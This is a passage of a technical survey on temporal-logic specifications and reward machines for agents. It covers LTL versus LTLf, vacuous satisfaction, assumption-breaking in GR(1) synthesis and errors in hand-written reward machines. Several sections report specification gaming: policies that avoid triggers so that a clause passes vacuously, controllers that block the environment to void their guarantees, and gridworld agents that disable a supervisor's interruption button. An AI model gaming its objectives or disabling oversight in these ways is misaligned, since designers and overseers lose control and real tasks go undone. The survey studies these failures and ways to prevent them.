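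The templates of Dwyer and colleagues apply over one of five "scopes": the whole run, before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another. For formulas about states, their convention is that a scope includes its starting state but not its ending state. They chose it because it was easy to encode and was the most common in the specifications they had collected, though three of those used the opposite convention.

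The last two scopes look almost identical in English. Take the requirement that the robot touches no decoration between picking up coffee and reaching the office. The "between" version applies only if the robot does reach the office:

G((coffee ∧ ¬office ∧ F office) → (¬decoration U office)).

The "after … until" version applies from the pickup onwards whether or not the robot arrives:

G((coffee ∧ ¬office) → (¬decoration W office)).

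In the trace {coffee}, {decoration}, ∅, …, the robot picks up the coffee, breaks a vase and never arrives. The "between" version accepts this trace and the "after … until" version rejects it.

Even a simple requirement about order can allow more than one formula. Menghi and colleagues discuss the requirement to visit the kitchen and the office, where the intended meaning is "in that order". An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but this accepts the trace {office}, {kitchen}, {office}, ∅, …, in which the robot visits the office both before and after the kitchen. Adding the condition ¬office U kitchen rules out the earlier visit. The coffee formula from the first section allows the same detour. This is harmless when fetching coffee, but it would matter if the robot had to clean its wheels before entering the office.

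### When the trace ends

English requirements rarely specify how long the system will run. A designer has to decide this when choosing between LTL and LTLf, and a formula that is sensible in one logic can be useless in the other.

Let a finite trace have positions 0 to n. In LTLf, G φ means that φ holds at every position from the current one to n, and F φ means that φ holds at some position in that range. Over an infinite trace, G F a means that a holds infinitely often, but over a finite trace it means that a holds at the last position, n. This is because G F a requires F a to hold at every position, including n, where F a is true only if a is true because no later positions exist. Conversely, if a is true at n, then F a is true at every position.

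Over a finite trace with last position n, F G a means the same as G F a, since both require exactly that a holds at n. F G a requires a to hold from some position through to the end, so a must hold at n. Conversely, if a holds at n, then n itself is such a position. The two formulas differ over infinite traces, where {a}, ∅, {a}, ∅, … satisfies G F a but not F G a.

This ruins the standard way of specifying a patrol. To keep a robot visiting places A and B, the Patrolling template in the catalogue by Menghi and colleagues gives

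G F A ∧ G F B,

which works over infinite traces. Over finite traces, it requires the robot to be at both A and B in the last state. If A and B are different places, no finite trace satisfies the formula. Even the trace {A}, {B}, {A}, {B}, a perfect four-step patrol, fails. With one place the formula is satisfiable but far too weak: a robot told G F A can ignore A for the whole shift, provided that it is there at the last step.

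A workable finite patrol has to limit how long the robot may stay away, and that requires care with the "next" operator. LTLf has two versions of it:

- Strong next, X φ, holds at position i if i < n and φ holds at i + 1.
- Weak next, written N φ here, holds at position i if i = n or φ holds at i + 1.

X φ and N φ differ only in the last state of a finite trace, where X φ is always false and N φ is always true. Infinite traces have no last state, so the two are equivalent there.

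Suppose the robot may never be away from either place for more than one step. The formula

G(A ∨ N A) ∧ G(B ∨ N B)

accepts {A}, {B}, {A}, {B}. With X in place of N, the last state would again have to be both A and B, and the formula would be unsatisfiable.

The blinking-light formula from the previous section, G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)), has the same problem. It requires every red step to have another red step two steps later, which is impossible for the last red step of a finite trace. In LTLf the formula is therefore true only if the light never comes on. Replacing X with N lets the light blink until the trace ends.

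Researchers have confused the two logics in print. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, trace one mistake through the literature on automated planning. A 2006 paper proposed taking the automaton for infinite traces, which accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often, and using it on finite traces by checking whether the run stops in an accepting state. A 2009 paper on a planning competition repeated the idea. De Giacomo and colleagues refute it with the formula

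F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b).

This is another kind of patrol, in which every visit to a leads to a later visit to b and vice versa. No finite trace satisfies it, but a finite run can reach accepting states in its infinite-trace automaton.

Another group, working on business processes, assumed that they could make a finite trace infinite by adding an "end" event that repeats forever while everything else is false. This often works. De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula "insensitive to infiniteness" if it always has the same truth value on a finite trace and on its padded version, and they give a test for this that ordinary LTL software can run. The office formula F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration passes, because coffee, office and decoration are all false in the padding. G F A fails, because a robot that finishes at A satisfies it on the finite trace but not on the padded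 one.

Of 18 standard templates from Declare, a language for describing business processes, 17 passed the test, which may explain why the confusion lasted so long. The one that failed is meant to forbid task b directly after task a. Because it uses strong next, it also prevents a from being the last task, which none of the informal descriptions in the Declare papers mention. Replacing strong next with weak next fixes this.

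A second problem with the exception is that the paper prints it as G(a ≡ X ¬b). Because ≡ means "if and only if", this formula would force b to follow every task other than a. The paper's description and counterexample instead fit the one-way version, G(a → X ¬b).

A formula can pass the test and still be unsafe to move from LTL to LTLf. The patrol formula with a and b passes because it is false on every finite trace, padded or not. The test compares truth values only on finite traces, so it can't detect that the intended behaviour is infinite.

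### Eighty-nine spacecraft requirements

The examples so far are small, and real requirements might need more than LTL can express. Bögli and colleagues tested this on the SpaceWire standard. They extracted all 89 requirements that described software behaviour over time, and a logician translated each into the simplest logic that expressed it naturally:

| Logic | Requirements |
|---|---|
| A single "always" around a condition | 32 |
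| LTL with further operators | 39 |
| Metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators | 15 |
| Signal temporal logic | 3 |

LTL could express 86 of the 89, though less naturally, because a chain of X operators can replace a time limit when time moves in steps. The other three concern data rates, such as a port that must run at 10 ± 1 megabits per second.

So the logic was rarely too weak, but the translations still involved choices. According to one requirement, if a device acknowledges an interrupt too soon, the result is "indeterminate" and a router can either discard the acknowledgement or pass it on repeatedly. The end of the formula for this requirement is

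G discarded ∨ G F passed_on.

The English permits two outcomes, but the formula requires one of them to continue forever. It also represents "repeatedly" as "infinitely often", although in LTLf the same formula would mean "in the last state". Bögli and colleagues leave logics of permission and obligation, fuzzy logics and branching-time logics to future work.

Another requirement applies when "the first Null is received without any errors". A Null is a filler signal that keeps the link active. The wording leaves unclear whether the next good Null counts if the first arrives damaged. With separate propositions for "first Null" and "no error", it doesn't count, because no later Null is the first. The logician used one proposition for the whole phrase, *firstNullReceivedWithoutError*. This keeps the formula short, but whoever writes the labelling function then has to decide whether a later Null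 counts.

The study shows how much LTL can express, but it is weak evidence that the formulas are right because it reports no independent second translation. Bögli and colleagues acknowledge that other readings are possible, but they expect little effect on their statistics, which count operators and propositions.

### What fixed templates settle

One response to these problems is to build formulas from templates instead of writing them from scratch. Dwyer and colleagues surveyed 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and matched 511 (92%) to a template in their catalogue. Three templates covered 80% of the total: something always holds, something never holds, or one event always leads to another. About ten specifications were clearly wrong, but the researchers counted them as matches to the correct template when the intention was plain. The 92% therefore measures how often a suitable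 template exists. Dwyer and colleagues believed that templates would also make specifications more correct, but they had run no experiment to test this.

Tested templates prevent many of the errors in the previous section, such as leaving out the G or putting X in the wrong place. They also settle small conventions, like whether a scope includes its first state. *Events in Property Patterns* extends the catalogue to changes in a variable's value, which covers the "turns on" problem.

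But a convention that the author never sees can be the wrong one. Smith, Avrunin and colleagues (2001), in *PROPEL*, tried to use the templates on real requirements and found that they missed some differences in meaning. Their example is "After the elevator button is pushed, the elevator closes its doors." It leaves six questions open:

- Can someone push the button several times before the doors close?
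- Can the doors close more than once afterwards?
- Can anything else happen in between?
- Can the doors close before the first push?
- Does anyone have to push the button at all?
- Does the rule apply again to later pushes?

With two answers to each question, the sentence has 64 versions. PROPEL, a tool then in development, presents each question to the person writing the requirement as a choice of English phrases next to a diagram of the automaton.

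FRET also uses restricted English. A requirement has slots for the scope, triggering condition, component, timing and response. The options for scope, condition and timing combine into 160 templates. Each sentence in FRET's language has one exact meaning, which the tool shows in words, diagrams and simulations. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes an extension of FRET to probabilistic requirements.

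The author still has to choose the right sentence. Pressburger starts from the requirement that an autopilot "shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected". A natural first attempt in FRET's English is "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". In FRET, "always" here means from the trigger onwards, so the sentence amounts to

G(selected → G maintain).

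Once the pilot has selected altitude hold, the aircraft must keep its altitude forever, even after the pilot switches the function off. Moving the condition to the end of the sentence gives the intended

G(selected → maintain).

The trace {selected, maintain}, ∅, … satisfies only the corrected version. Pressburger revises the requirement again so that it applies only in cruising mode, a restriction absent from the original English. FRET can also produce formulas for finite and infinite traces, so someone still has to decide whether the run ends.

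## Can a system satisfy a specification and still defeat its purpose?

The wrong formulas so far came from slips or from ambiguous sentences. A formula can also be a fair translation of its requirement and still let a useless system pass. For example,

G(request → F grant)

requires a grant at or after every request. A system that never receives a request satisfies the formula without granting anything, because the left side of the implication is never true. The trace ∅, ∅, … is enough.

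Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 as "antecedent failure", the antecedent being the left side of the implication. Most researchers now call it vacuous satisfaction, or vacuity. In hardware, the requests usually come from outside, but a learning agent can often influence whether they come, so it can learn to avoid them.

### Testing for vacuity

Ball and Kupferman give the standard definition of vacuous satisfaction in *Vacuity in Testing*. A system satisfies a formula φ vacuously if it satisfies φ but some part of φ does not affect the result, meaning that the system would still satisfy φ whatever replaced that part.

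Nobody can try every replacement, but if ψ occurs only once in the formula, trying the hardest one is enough. Write the request formula without the arrow:

G(¬request ∨ F grant).

Because *grant* is not negated in the formula, making *grant* true less often can only make the formula harder to satisfy. The formula is therefore hardest to satisfy when *grant* is replaced with "false", which turns it into G ¬request. A system that satisfies G ¬request also satisfies the formula whatever replaces *grant*.

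A negation does apply to *request*, so replacing *request* with "true" makes the formula hardest to satisfy. The result is G F grant, which holds if grants keep coming forever. A robot that brings coffee to the office every ten minutes satisfies this formula whether or not anyone asks for coffee. Vacuity therefore covers systems that ignore the request as well as systems that never get one.

The one-replacement test can fail when the same proposition occurs twice. The formula X p ∨ X ¬p is true on every infinite trace, so it requires nothing. Replacing the first p with "false" leaves X ¬p, and replacing the second with "true" leaves X p. If p holds at step 1 in some of the system's runs but not in others, the system fails both new formulas, so each p appears to matter. Replacing both at once with a fresh proposition x gives X x ∨ X ¬x, which is still always true, so this version of the test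 correctly shows that p doesn't matter. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) describe how researchers revised the original definition to handle such cases, and extend it to logics that describe branching futures.

When the evidence is a set of test runs rather than a proof about the whole system, a vacuous pass has two possible explanations. The system may never be able to trigger the clause, which Ball and Kupferman call strong vacuity, or the tests may just not have triggered it, in which case more tests are needed. Test runs alone can't show which explanation is correct, and they are often the only evidence available for a learned policy.

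Ball and Kupferman apply the same idea to automata by asking whether the tests would still pass if someone deleted a transition. In the office machine from the first section, a robot that enters the office before it has coffee takes the transition from Start back to itself. If no test run includes an early visit to the office, deleting that transition changes no test result, and the designer learns which test is missing.

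### IBM's experience with hardware

The best-known figures on how often formulas pass vacuously come from chip design, where engineers use model-checking software to prove that every possible run of a design satisfies a formula. Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa wrote in 1997 that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first model-checking runs on a new design. The engineers also examined example traces for the formulas that passed non-vacuously and found problems in about 10% of them.

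These figures summarise one team's experience with hardware in the 1990s, and you would expect the most mistakes in first runs. The number for robots could well be very different.

Beer and colleagues added that vacuous passes "always" pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. That makes sense for hardware, where an engineer who writes a clause about requests expects requests to arrive. It doesn't carry over to every objective for an agent. Compare

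G(request → F coffee_delivered)

G(spill → F mopped).

A robot that stays out of earshot satisfies the first formula vacuously but is useless, while a robot that never spills anything satisfies the second vacuously and is better than one that spills and mops. The two cases are identical in the logic because the trigger never occurs in either, so someone has to know whether the author wanted it to occur.

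### Policies that avoid the trigger

Bacchiani measured vacuity in policies that agents had learned. The main experiment uses FrozenLake, a small maze in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. The specification, read over finite traces, is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The last clause requires that if the agent ever steps on a square labelled *act*, it steps on a square labelled *reset* then or later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through *act* and then *reset*, and the other avoids *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

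The audit replaces *reset* with "false", its hardest replacement, which leaves

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act.

A successful run that also satisfies this formula never needed *reset*. The conditional vacuity score V of a policy is the probability that a run is of this kind, given that it satisfies the original formula:

V = 1 − Pr(the run violates the strengthened formula | it satisfies the original).

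A policy that always avoids *act* scores 1, and one that always goes through *act* and *reset* scores 0. A policy that never satisfies the original formula has no score. If the score were not conditioned on success, a policy could look non-vacuous just by failing.

Bacchiani trained agents with three kinds of reward, using 50 random seeds for each. The task-only reward came from the maze and did not depend on the formula. Agents received the sparse reward at the end of a run if the trace satisfied the formula. The shaped reward added rewards during the run, based on how close the run was to satisfying the formula. From each policy's vacuity score, he subtracted the average score of the other policies with similar satisfaction and task reward. A positive result, or excess, means the policy was more vacuous than its peers.

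| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoided *act* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task-only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is an inference from the other figures. The maze is deterministic, so a fixed policy always takes the same route and scores exactly 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports a positive excess for 44 of the 50 sparse policies, which must therefore have scored 1. Counts of 28 and 24 for the other two groups then reproduce all three averages to three decimal places. (One task-only policy never satisfied the formula, so it has no score.)

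The counts are easier to interpret than the averages. About half of the shaped policies still avoided the trigger, so the negative average for shaped reward does not mean that shaping solved the problem. The excess only compares policies with each other, so the three averages must be close to zero overall.

The sparse reward favoured avoidance even though it is the same for either route. This may be because an agent that wanders onto *act* before it has learned to find *reset* gets no reward, so the other route is rewarded more often early in training. Bacchiani didn't test this explanation. The pattern persisted when he changed the size of the reward, the learning settings and the learning algorithm, but he observed it in only one small maze.

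Nobody stated whether visiting *act* was desirable, so it's not obvious that the 44 sparse policies did anything wrong. Avoiding *act* is right if it means "trip the alarm", but if it means "start the machine" and the author wanted the machine started, the formula should have included F act. Either way, a perfect satisfaction score gives a reviewer no evidence about what these policies would do after stepping on *act*.

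### When every policy gives the same answer

In other environments, the reward made no difference. One was Taxi, a standard task in which the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added the clause

G(maintenance_flag → F visit_R),

so that a maintenance warning creates a duty to visit location R. He trained five policies with each kind of reward, and all 15 completed the trip without ever entering the maintenance situation. They all satisfied the clause, and none of them showed that it could carry out the maintenance visit.

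Bacchiani classifies Taxi as a case where the environment fixes the role of the clause. The reported evidence is that all 15 policies did the same thing. This is weaker than the evidence for FrozenLake, where he calculated that the lowest vacuity score any successful policy could achieve was 0, so avoidance was the learner's choice. The Taxi policies could all have preferred an easy route when a harder one existed.

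A version of the office gridworld gave a similar result for G ¬decoration. The map has a route around the decorations that adds no distance, so policies avoided them whether or not their reward included the formula. Their success is therefore poor evidence that training on the formula taught them to avoid decorations, and they might not avoid them on a map where the detour is long.

Vacuity can also be harmless by design. Another office specification let the robot collect coffee and mail in either order. Each robot picked one order, so the part of the formula about the other order did not affect whether the robot satisfied it. Roughly half of the 300 audited policies were vacuous in this way, as expected from a formula that offers a choice.

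The opposite happened with a simulated water tank, whose controller must keep the level within bounds without switching modes too quickly. The tank's dynamics force the controller to switch, so policies trained on the formula kept triggering the switching clauses and scored 0 for vacuity.

Bacchiani recommends tests that force the trigger to occur, which seems right for any clause that matters in an emergency. He also suggests preferring, or retraining towards, a policy that exercises the clause. I would be more careful with that advice, because for the spill formula it would favour a robot that spills coffee. Starting some test runs with coffee already on the floor would show whether the robot mops, without favouring robots that spill.

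### Did the clause affect training?

A policy can exercise a clause without learning from it. In the counts above, 21 of the task-only policies in FrozenLake went through *act* and then *reset*, even though their reward did not include the formula.

Bacchiani proves that it can be misleading to weaken the clause, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose every trace that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weaker one, and some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. Then that policy also satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1, so it is optimal for both objectives.

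Removing the *reset* clause from the FrozenLake formula leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Both eight-move routes are optimal before and after the change, so if the agent switches routes, it may only have broken the tie differently.

Bacchiani also checked how often such an experiment would be usable with published specifications. He took 149 formulas from DeepLTL, a method for training agents on many LTL tasks, and 24 reward machine tasks. These 173 specifications contained 4,526 occurrences of subformulas that someone could try to weaken. Only 631 (14%) passed a basic screen. The most common problem, in 3,482 cases, was that weakening one occurrence produced the same formula as weakening another, so retraining an agent couldn't show which of them had mattered.

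This audit's result is about an experiment that people might use to explain a policy's behaviour. It doesn't show that any of the 173 specifications is wrong, because Bacchiani trained no agents on them and a good formula can fail the screen.

He ran a better experiment in FrozenLake, training 50 agents to reach the goal through *act* and 50 to reach it without touching *act*. No policy can satisfy both objectives, so a shared optimum can't explain a difference. All 100 agents learned their own objective, and the two groups visited clearly different squares.

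I think "invalid" is slightly too strong for the original experiment. Bacchiani also proves that the sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, yet 50 seeds of each were enough to show that they tend to produce different ones. Retraining without a clause could reveal a similar tendency with enough seeds, but it wouldn't show that the agent needed the clause to behave as it did.

### Breaking an assumption on purpose

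A designer who worries about a missing trigger might add a statement that the trigger does occur. If the robot controls the trigger, this can go into the task, as with F act. But the robot doesn't send the requests for coffee, so a statement that requests keep coming has to be an assumption about the environment. The specification then has the form

assumption → guarantee.

A specification of the form "assumption implies guarantee" is true whenever the assumption is false. A system that can make the assumption false can therefore satisfy the specification without meeting the guarantee.

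Most of the research on this comes from reactive synthesis, in which software computes a controller from a formula. The controller must satisfy the formula however the environment behaves. If no controller can, the software reports that the specification is unrealizable. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares the loophole to a coach who promises to win a match if no player on the team gets hurt, then injures one when the match is going badly.

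The simplest formal example is in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008). Let *out* be a signal that the system itself controls, and suppose somebody adds the assumption F out to a requirement φ. The result is

F out → φ, which is equivalent to G ¬out ∨ φ.

The system can keep *out* off forever and ignore φ. Few people would write this assumption deliberately, but Bloem and colleagues give an example that looks much more reasonable. Here r is a request and g is a grant:

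(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The left side contains two assumptions. Requests keep coming forever, and after each request the environment sends no further request until it gets a grant. The guarantee on the right is that a grant follows each request one step later.

Now consider a system that never grants anything. If a request arrives at step i, the second assumption requires ¬r W g from step i + 1 onwards. Since g never happens, the environment can only comply by never sending another request. That leaves it with three options:

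- It waits forever for its grant. Requests then stop, so G F r is false.
- It loses patience and sends a second request. The second assumption is then false.
- It never sends a request in the first place, so G F r is false again.

The left side of the implication is always false, so the system satisfies the specification. In the trace {r}, ∅, ∅, …, for example, somebody makes one request and never gets a response.

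A useful system does exist, since granting at every step satisfies the guarantee whatever the environment does. But the formula rejects only runs in which the assumptions hold and the guarantee fails, so it doesn't rank this system above any other that avoids such runs.

This is another case of vacuity, this time caused by the system. The system that never grants would still satisfy the specification if the guarantee were replaced with "false".

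Sometimes the environment violates an assumption without the system causing it. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When 100 or more arrive, the formula no longer requires anything, so a controller that stops serving planes altogether still satisfies it. A controller that kept serving planes as well as it could would be preferable.

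### A stricter reading that only partly helps

Many synthesis tools use a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, because synthesis from full LTL takes a great deal of computation. The usual GR(1) algorithm uses a stricter interpretation of the implication, which closes the loophole in the example above.

Under the stricter reading, the system must obey its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has obeyed its safety assumptions. This reading depends on the difference between safety and liveness. A run violates a safety property at some identifiable step, as when the robot hits a decoration. A liveness property says that something eventually happens, so no finite part of a run can violate it.

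The guarantee G(r → X g) is a safety property. A system that ignores a request violates it one step later, before the environment has broken any safety assumption, so the system loses. If the guarantee is instead G(r → F g), the grant may come at any time, so no finite delay violates the guarantee. Bloem and colleagues point out that the system can then again withhold every grant and force the environment to violate an assumption.

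*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a real tool doing something similar. The example is a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners while a second robot acts as a moving obstacle. The specification assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it can't block the middle forever.

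The robot and the obstacle are meant to take turns, but the synthesis tool slugs produced a different solution. Once the obstacle moves to the upper row, the robot steps into the lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption becomes false and the robot no longer has to visit its own corners. If the obstacle is slow to leave its starting place, the robot stays in the middle passage instead. Majumdar and colleagues tried larger versions of the maze, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time.

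### How common are these specifications?

A specification is "non-well-separated" if it allows the system to win by forcing the environment to violate the specification's assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, checked 79 specifications and concluded that the problem was common.

The check applies the earlier replacement idea before any controller exists. As Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) describe in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, the software keeps the assumptions, removes the system's other obligations and gives it a liveness guarantee that is impossible to meet. If the system can still win from some state that the environment can reach, it can do so only by breaking an assumption. Maoz and Ringert's version also finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language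 and its tools, includes this analysis.

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports that an early specification assumed the station sensor's reading stays the same while the forklift is stopped. This assumption describes the hardware sensibly, but it becomes dangerous when combined with any assumption that the reading will eventually change, because the forklift can violate the second assumption by standing still. The developers found such behaviour by inspecting controllers, until the controllers became too large to inspect.

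*Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) reports on 20 students who worked in teams of two and wrote 88 specifications over a semester. The students were good programmers with no background in formal methods. Six of the ten teams reported non-well-separated specifications, and in many cases discovered the problem only after watching the controller run. One team's specification was realizable, but the resulting controller met none of the specification's guarantees.

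Another team wrote an assumption that was off by one time step. Their robot could develop an engine problem, and they assumed that the problem would be gone in the same step in which the robot reached its starting point. In Spectra, the environment moves first in each step, so the engine's state was set before the robot's next location was known. The robot could break the assumption by arriving while the engine problem was still present, and then it no longer had to meet its guarantees. The students fixed this by moving the repair one step later. This is the same kind of error as a missing X, but in an assumption.

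The tools helped less as the specifications grew. One team asked for a strategy showing how the system could force a violation and got one with over 150 states, which they found practically impossible to follow. Every team also found bugs in specifications that were both realizable and well-separated, so passing those checks didn't prove that a specification was good.

A failed check doesn't always mean that something is wrong, so an engineer still has to look at each case. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) notes that a forced violation may be intended, for example after the environment does something that can't happen in reality but that the assumptions fail to exclude.

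### Controllers that leave the environment a way to comply

Majumdar and colleagues changed the synthesis algorithm so that it no longer returns blocking strategies. They added a requirement called non-conflictingness, which means that at every point in a run, the environment must still have some way of continuing that meets its liveness assumptions. In the small maze, the new algorithm produces the strategy in which the robots take turns.

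A designer couldn't have achieved this by writing a better LTL formula, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, while non-conflictingness depends on the other ways a run could have continued. Suppose the obstacle never returns to the lower left corner. The robot did nothing wrong if the obstacle was free to go there, but it did do something wrong if it was occupying the corner the whole time, even if the obstacle's moves were identical in both cases. The first section's description of an author's intent as a set of acceptable traces, I, is therefore too simple when the author also cares about what others were free to do.

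In theory, the new algorithm's cost grows at the same rate as the standard one's when both work on whole sets of states at once. In practice it was slower. Majumdar and colleagues tested both on the original mazes and on a version in which the obstacle can jump over the robot, so that blocking is impossible:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Can the robot block? | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
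|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | Yes | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | Yes | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |
| 3 × 20 | No | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | No | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

The first two rows make the new algorithm look worse than it is, because the standard algorithm's small controllers only block the other robot. In the last two rows, which are a fairer comparison, the new controllers were about 1.5 and 3 times as large as the standard ones and took about 4 and 27 times as long to compute.

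The method also assumes that the environment can comply in whatever way the controller leaves open. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. A strategy that leaves only the direct path open would still block the obstacle, because the model doesn't include recharging. The algorithm handles only GR(1) specifications and offers no fallback if every winning strategy conflicts with the environment.

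*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) has a similar aim. Its "kind" controllers never prevent the environment from satisfying its assumptions, even when doing so would let them win. The paper also provides faster ways to detect specifications that allow controllers to win this way. Conner and colleagues note that kind controllers don't always exist.

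Conner and colleagues check the output of the synthesis algorithm rather than change the algorithm. Their software builds controllers that coordinate a robot's abilities, such as planning a path and moving an arm, any of which can fail and need another attempt. Some specifications that included fairness assumptions about these attempts were realizable but produced controllers that could enter a loop from which the goal was unreachable. The software now searches each controller for such loops and does not install one that has them. Conner and colleagues say that this check does not establish non-conflictingness.

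### What this means for a learning agent

Synthesis software produced these controllers, but an agent trained on the whole implication would have the same incentive. A policy that always breaks the assumption satisfies the formula with probability 1, and no other policy can score higher. Whether the agent finds that policy would depend on how easy it is to learn compared with doing the task.

The designer could instead train on the guarantee alone. A synthesis tool often needs the assumption because without it no controller can meet the guarantee in every possible environment. A learning agent only has to do as well as possible in the environment it meets, so its objective can omit the assumption, and the agent then gets no reward just for breaking it.

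But this gives the agent a different reason to interfere with its environment, as another of Bacchiani's experiments shows. In Safe Interruptibility, a gridworld from DeepMind, a supervisor sometimes stops the agent before it reaches the goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. With the task reward alone, 47 of 50 policies pressed the button. Policies trained with G ¬button_pressed added to F goal never pressed it. They satisfied the formula only half the time, the best possible rate without the button.

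## What goes wrong in hand-written reward machines?

A designer who writes a reward machine by hand has to choose every state, transition and reward. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) calls this "challenging and prone to errors" for any non-trivial task, but doesn't count the errors.

Most of the examples below alter the coffee machine from the first section, in the version where delivery pays 1 and ends the episode.

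### Missing transitions

The office gridworld has eight propositions (coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations), so the transition function δᵤ needs entries for 2⁸ = 256 labels in each machine state. In practice, the designer draws a few arrows, and a default covers the other labels. In the encoding that Parac and colleagues use, the machine stays in its current state if no outgoing arrow matches the label.

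This default is usually right, but it hides omissions. Suppose the designer draws the arrow from Start to Failed for a decoration but forgets the one from Carrying to Failed. The robot avoids decorations until it has coffee, then walks straight through them if that is quicker. The software reports no error, because the default covers the missing arrow. The training results also look fine, since every run earns at least as much reward as it would with the correct machine.

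A missing transition from Carrying to Delivered is much easier to notice than a missing prohibition, because the robot never earns any reward. Missing prohibitions are the omissions most likely to go uncorrected.

Another error arises if the robot can put the coffee down but no arrow leads from Carrying back to Start. The machine then stays in Carrying after the robot drops the coffee. If carrying coffee slows the robot down, its best policy is to drop the coffee immediately and go to the office empty-handed.

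### Two propositions at once

Each arrow has a condition on the label, called a guard. Toro Icarte and colleagues guard the delivery arrow with office ∧ ¬decoration, not just office. The extra condition makes no difference on a map where no square has both labels. But if somebody puts a vase in the office, the label {office, decoration} matches both of the plain guards *office* and *decoration*, and the outcome may depend on which arrow the software checks first. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes software that builds machines from data, with constraints that rule out such overlaps, and anyone writing a machine by hand needs to check for them too.

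Handling every overlap makes a machine bigger. For the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, Parac and colleagues draw a machine that allows A to share a square with B, and C with D. It has four paths from start to finish, whereas a simple chain has one. The simple chain advances only one state on the label {A, B}, so the robot must stay another step or come back later to get credit for B.

Two published versions of the coffee machine differ when the coffee and the office share a square. In the version by Toro Icarte and colleagues, reaching the coffee always leads to Carrying, as in F(coffee ∧ X F office). The version by Parac and colleagues has an extra arrow straight from Start to the accepting state on {coffee, office}, as in F(coffee ∧ F office). On a map with no shared squares, both machines accept the same runs, but the extra arrow still has side effects, discussed below under shaping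 and noise.

### Failure states and penalties

A designer might replace the Failed state with a penalty, so that the robot can carry on after an accident. The size of the penalty then matters a great deal. Take a discount factor of 0.9, with the first step undiscounted. Suppose that a careful route delivers the coffee at step 20, while a shortcut breaks a vase at step 5 and delivers at step 10. The shortcut gains

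0.9⁹ − 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.25,

and a penalty of r at step 5 costs 0.9⁴ r ≈ 0.66r. The robot therefore breaks the vase for any penalty below about 0.38. With a Failed state that ends the episode and pays nothing, the shortcut is worth zero and the robot takes the careful route.

A Failed state can also backfire. The machines that Varricchione and colleagues build give a reward of −1 on every transition until the goal and 0 on reaching it, which encourages speed. They have no failure state, but suppose a designer copies this scheme and adds one that ends the episode. Without discounting, delivering at step 10 gives a total reward of −9, while walking into a vase at step 2 gives −2. The robot learns to break the nearest vase because that ends the penalties soonest. To prevent this, the total reward for failing has to be lower than the total for the slowest delivery that the designer would still want.

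### An order that the task does not need

A machine can also require steps in a particular order when the task doesn't need it. Toro Icarte and colleagues found this problem when they took ten crafting tasks from a Minecraft-like gridworld. The original tasks were fixed sequences, such as "get iron, get wood, use factory" for making a bridge, although the agent can collect the iron and the wood in either order. They removed an unnecessary ordering from six of the ten tasks. These orderings weren't mistakes in the original tasks, because the format could only express complete sequences, but anyone who had copied the sequences into reward machines would have kept them.

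The harm is usually inefficiency. If the wood is nearby and the iron is far away, a reward machine that requires iron first makes the agent walk past the wood and come back for it.

Varricchione and colleagues generate machines that avoid this. The designer writes a planning domain, which lists a few abstract actions with the requirements and effects of each. For example, using the factory requires wood and iron, consumes them and produces a bridge. An algorithm then finds every partial-order plan for the goal, meaning a plan that fixes the order of two actions only where one depends on the other. The bridge has two plans, one for an iron bridge and one for a rope bridge made from wood and grass, and each lets the agent collect the two materials in either order. The "maximally permissive" machine accepts every sequence that fits at least one of the plans.

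The best policy under the permissive machine is provably at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from a single plan, because any policy that works with the single plan is still available under the permissive machine.

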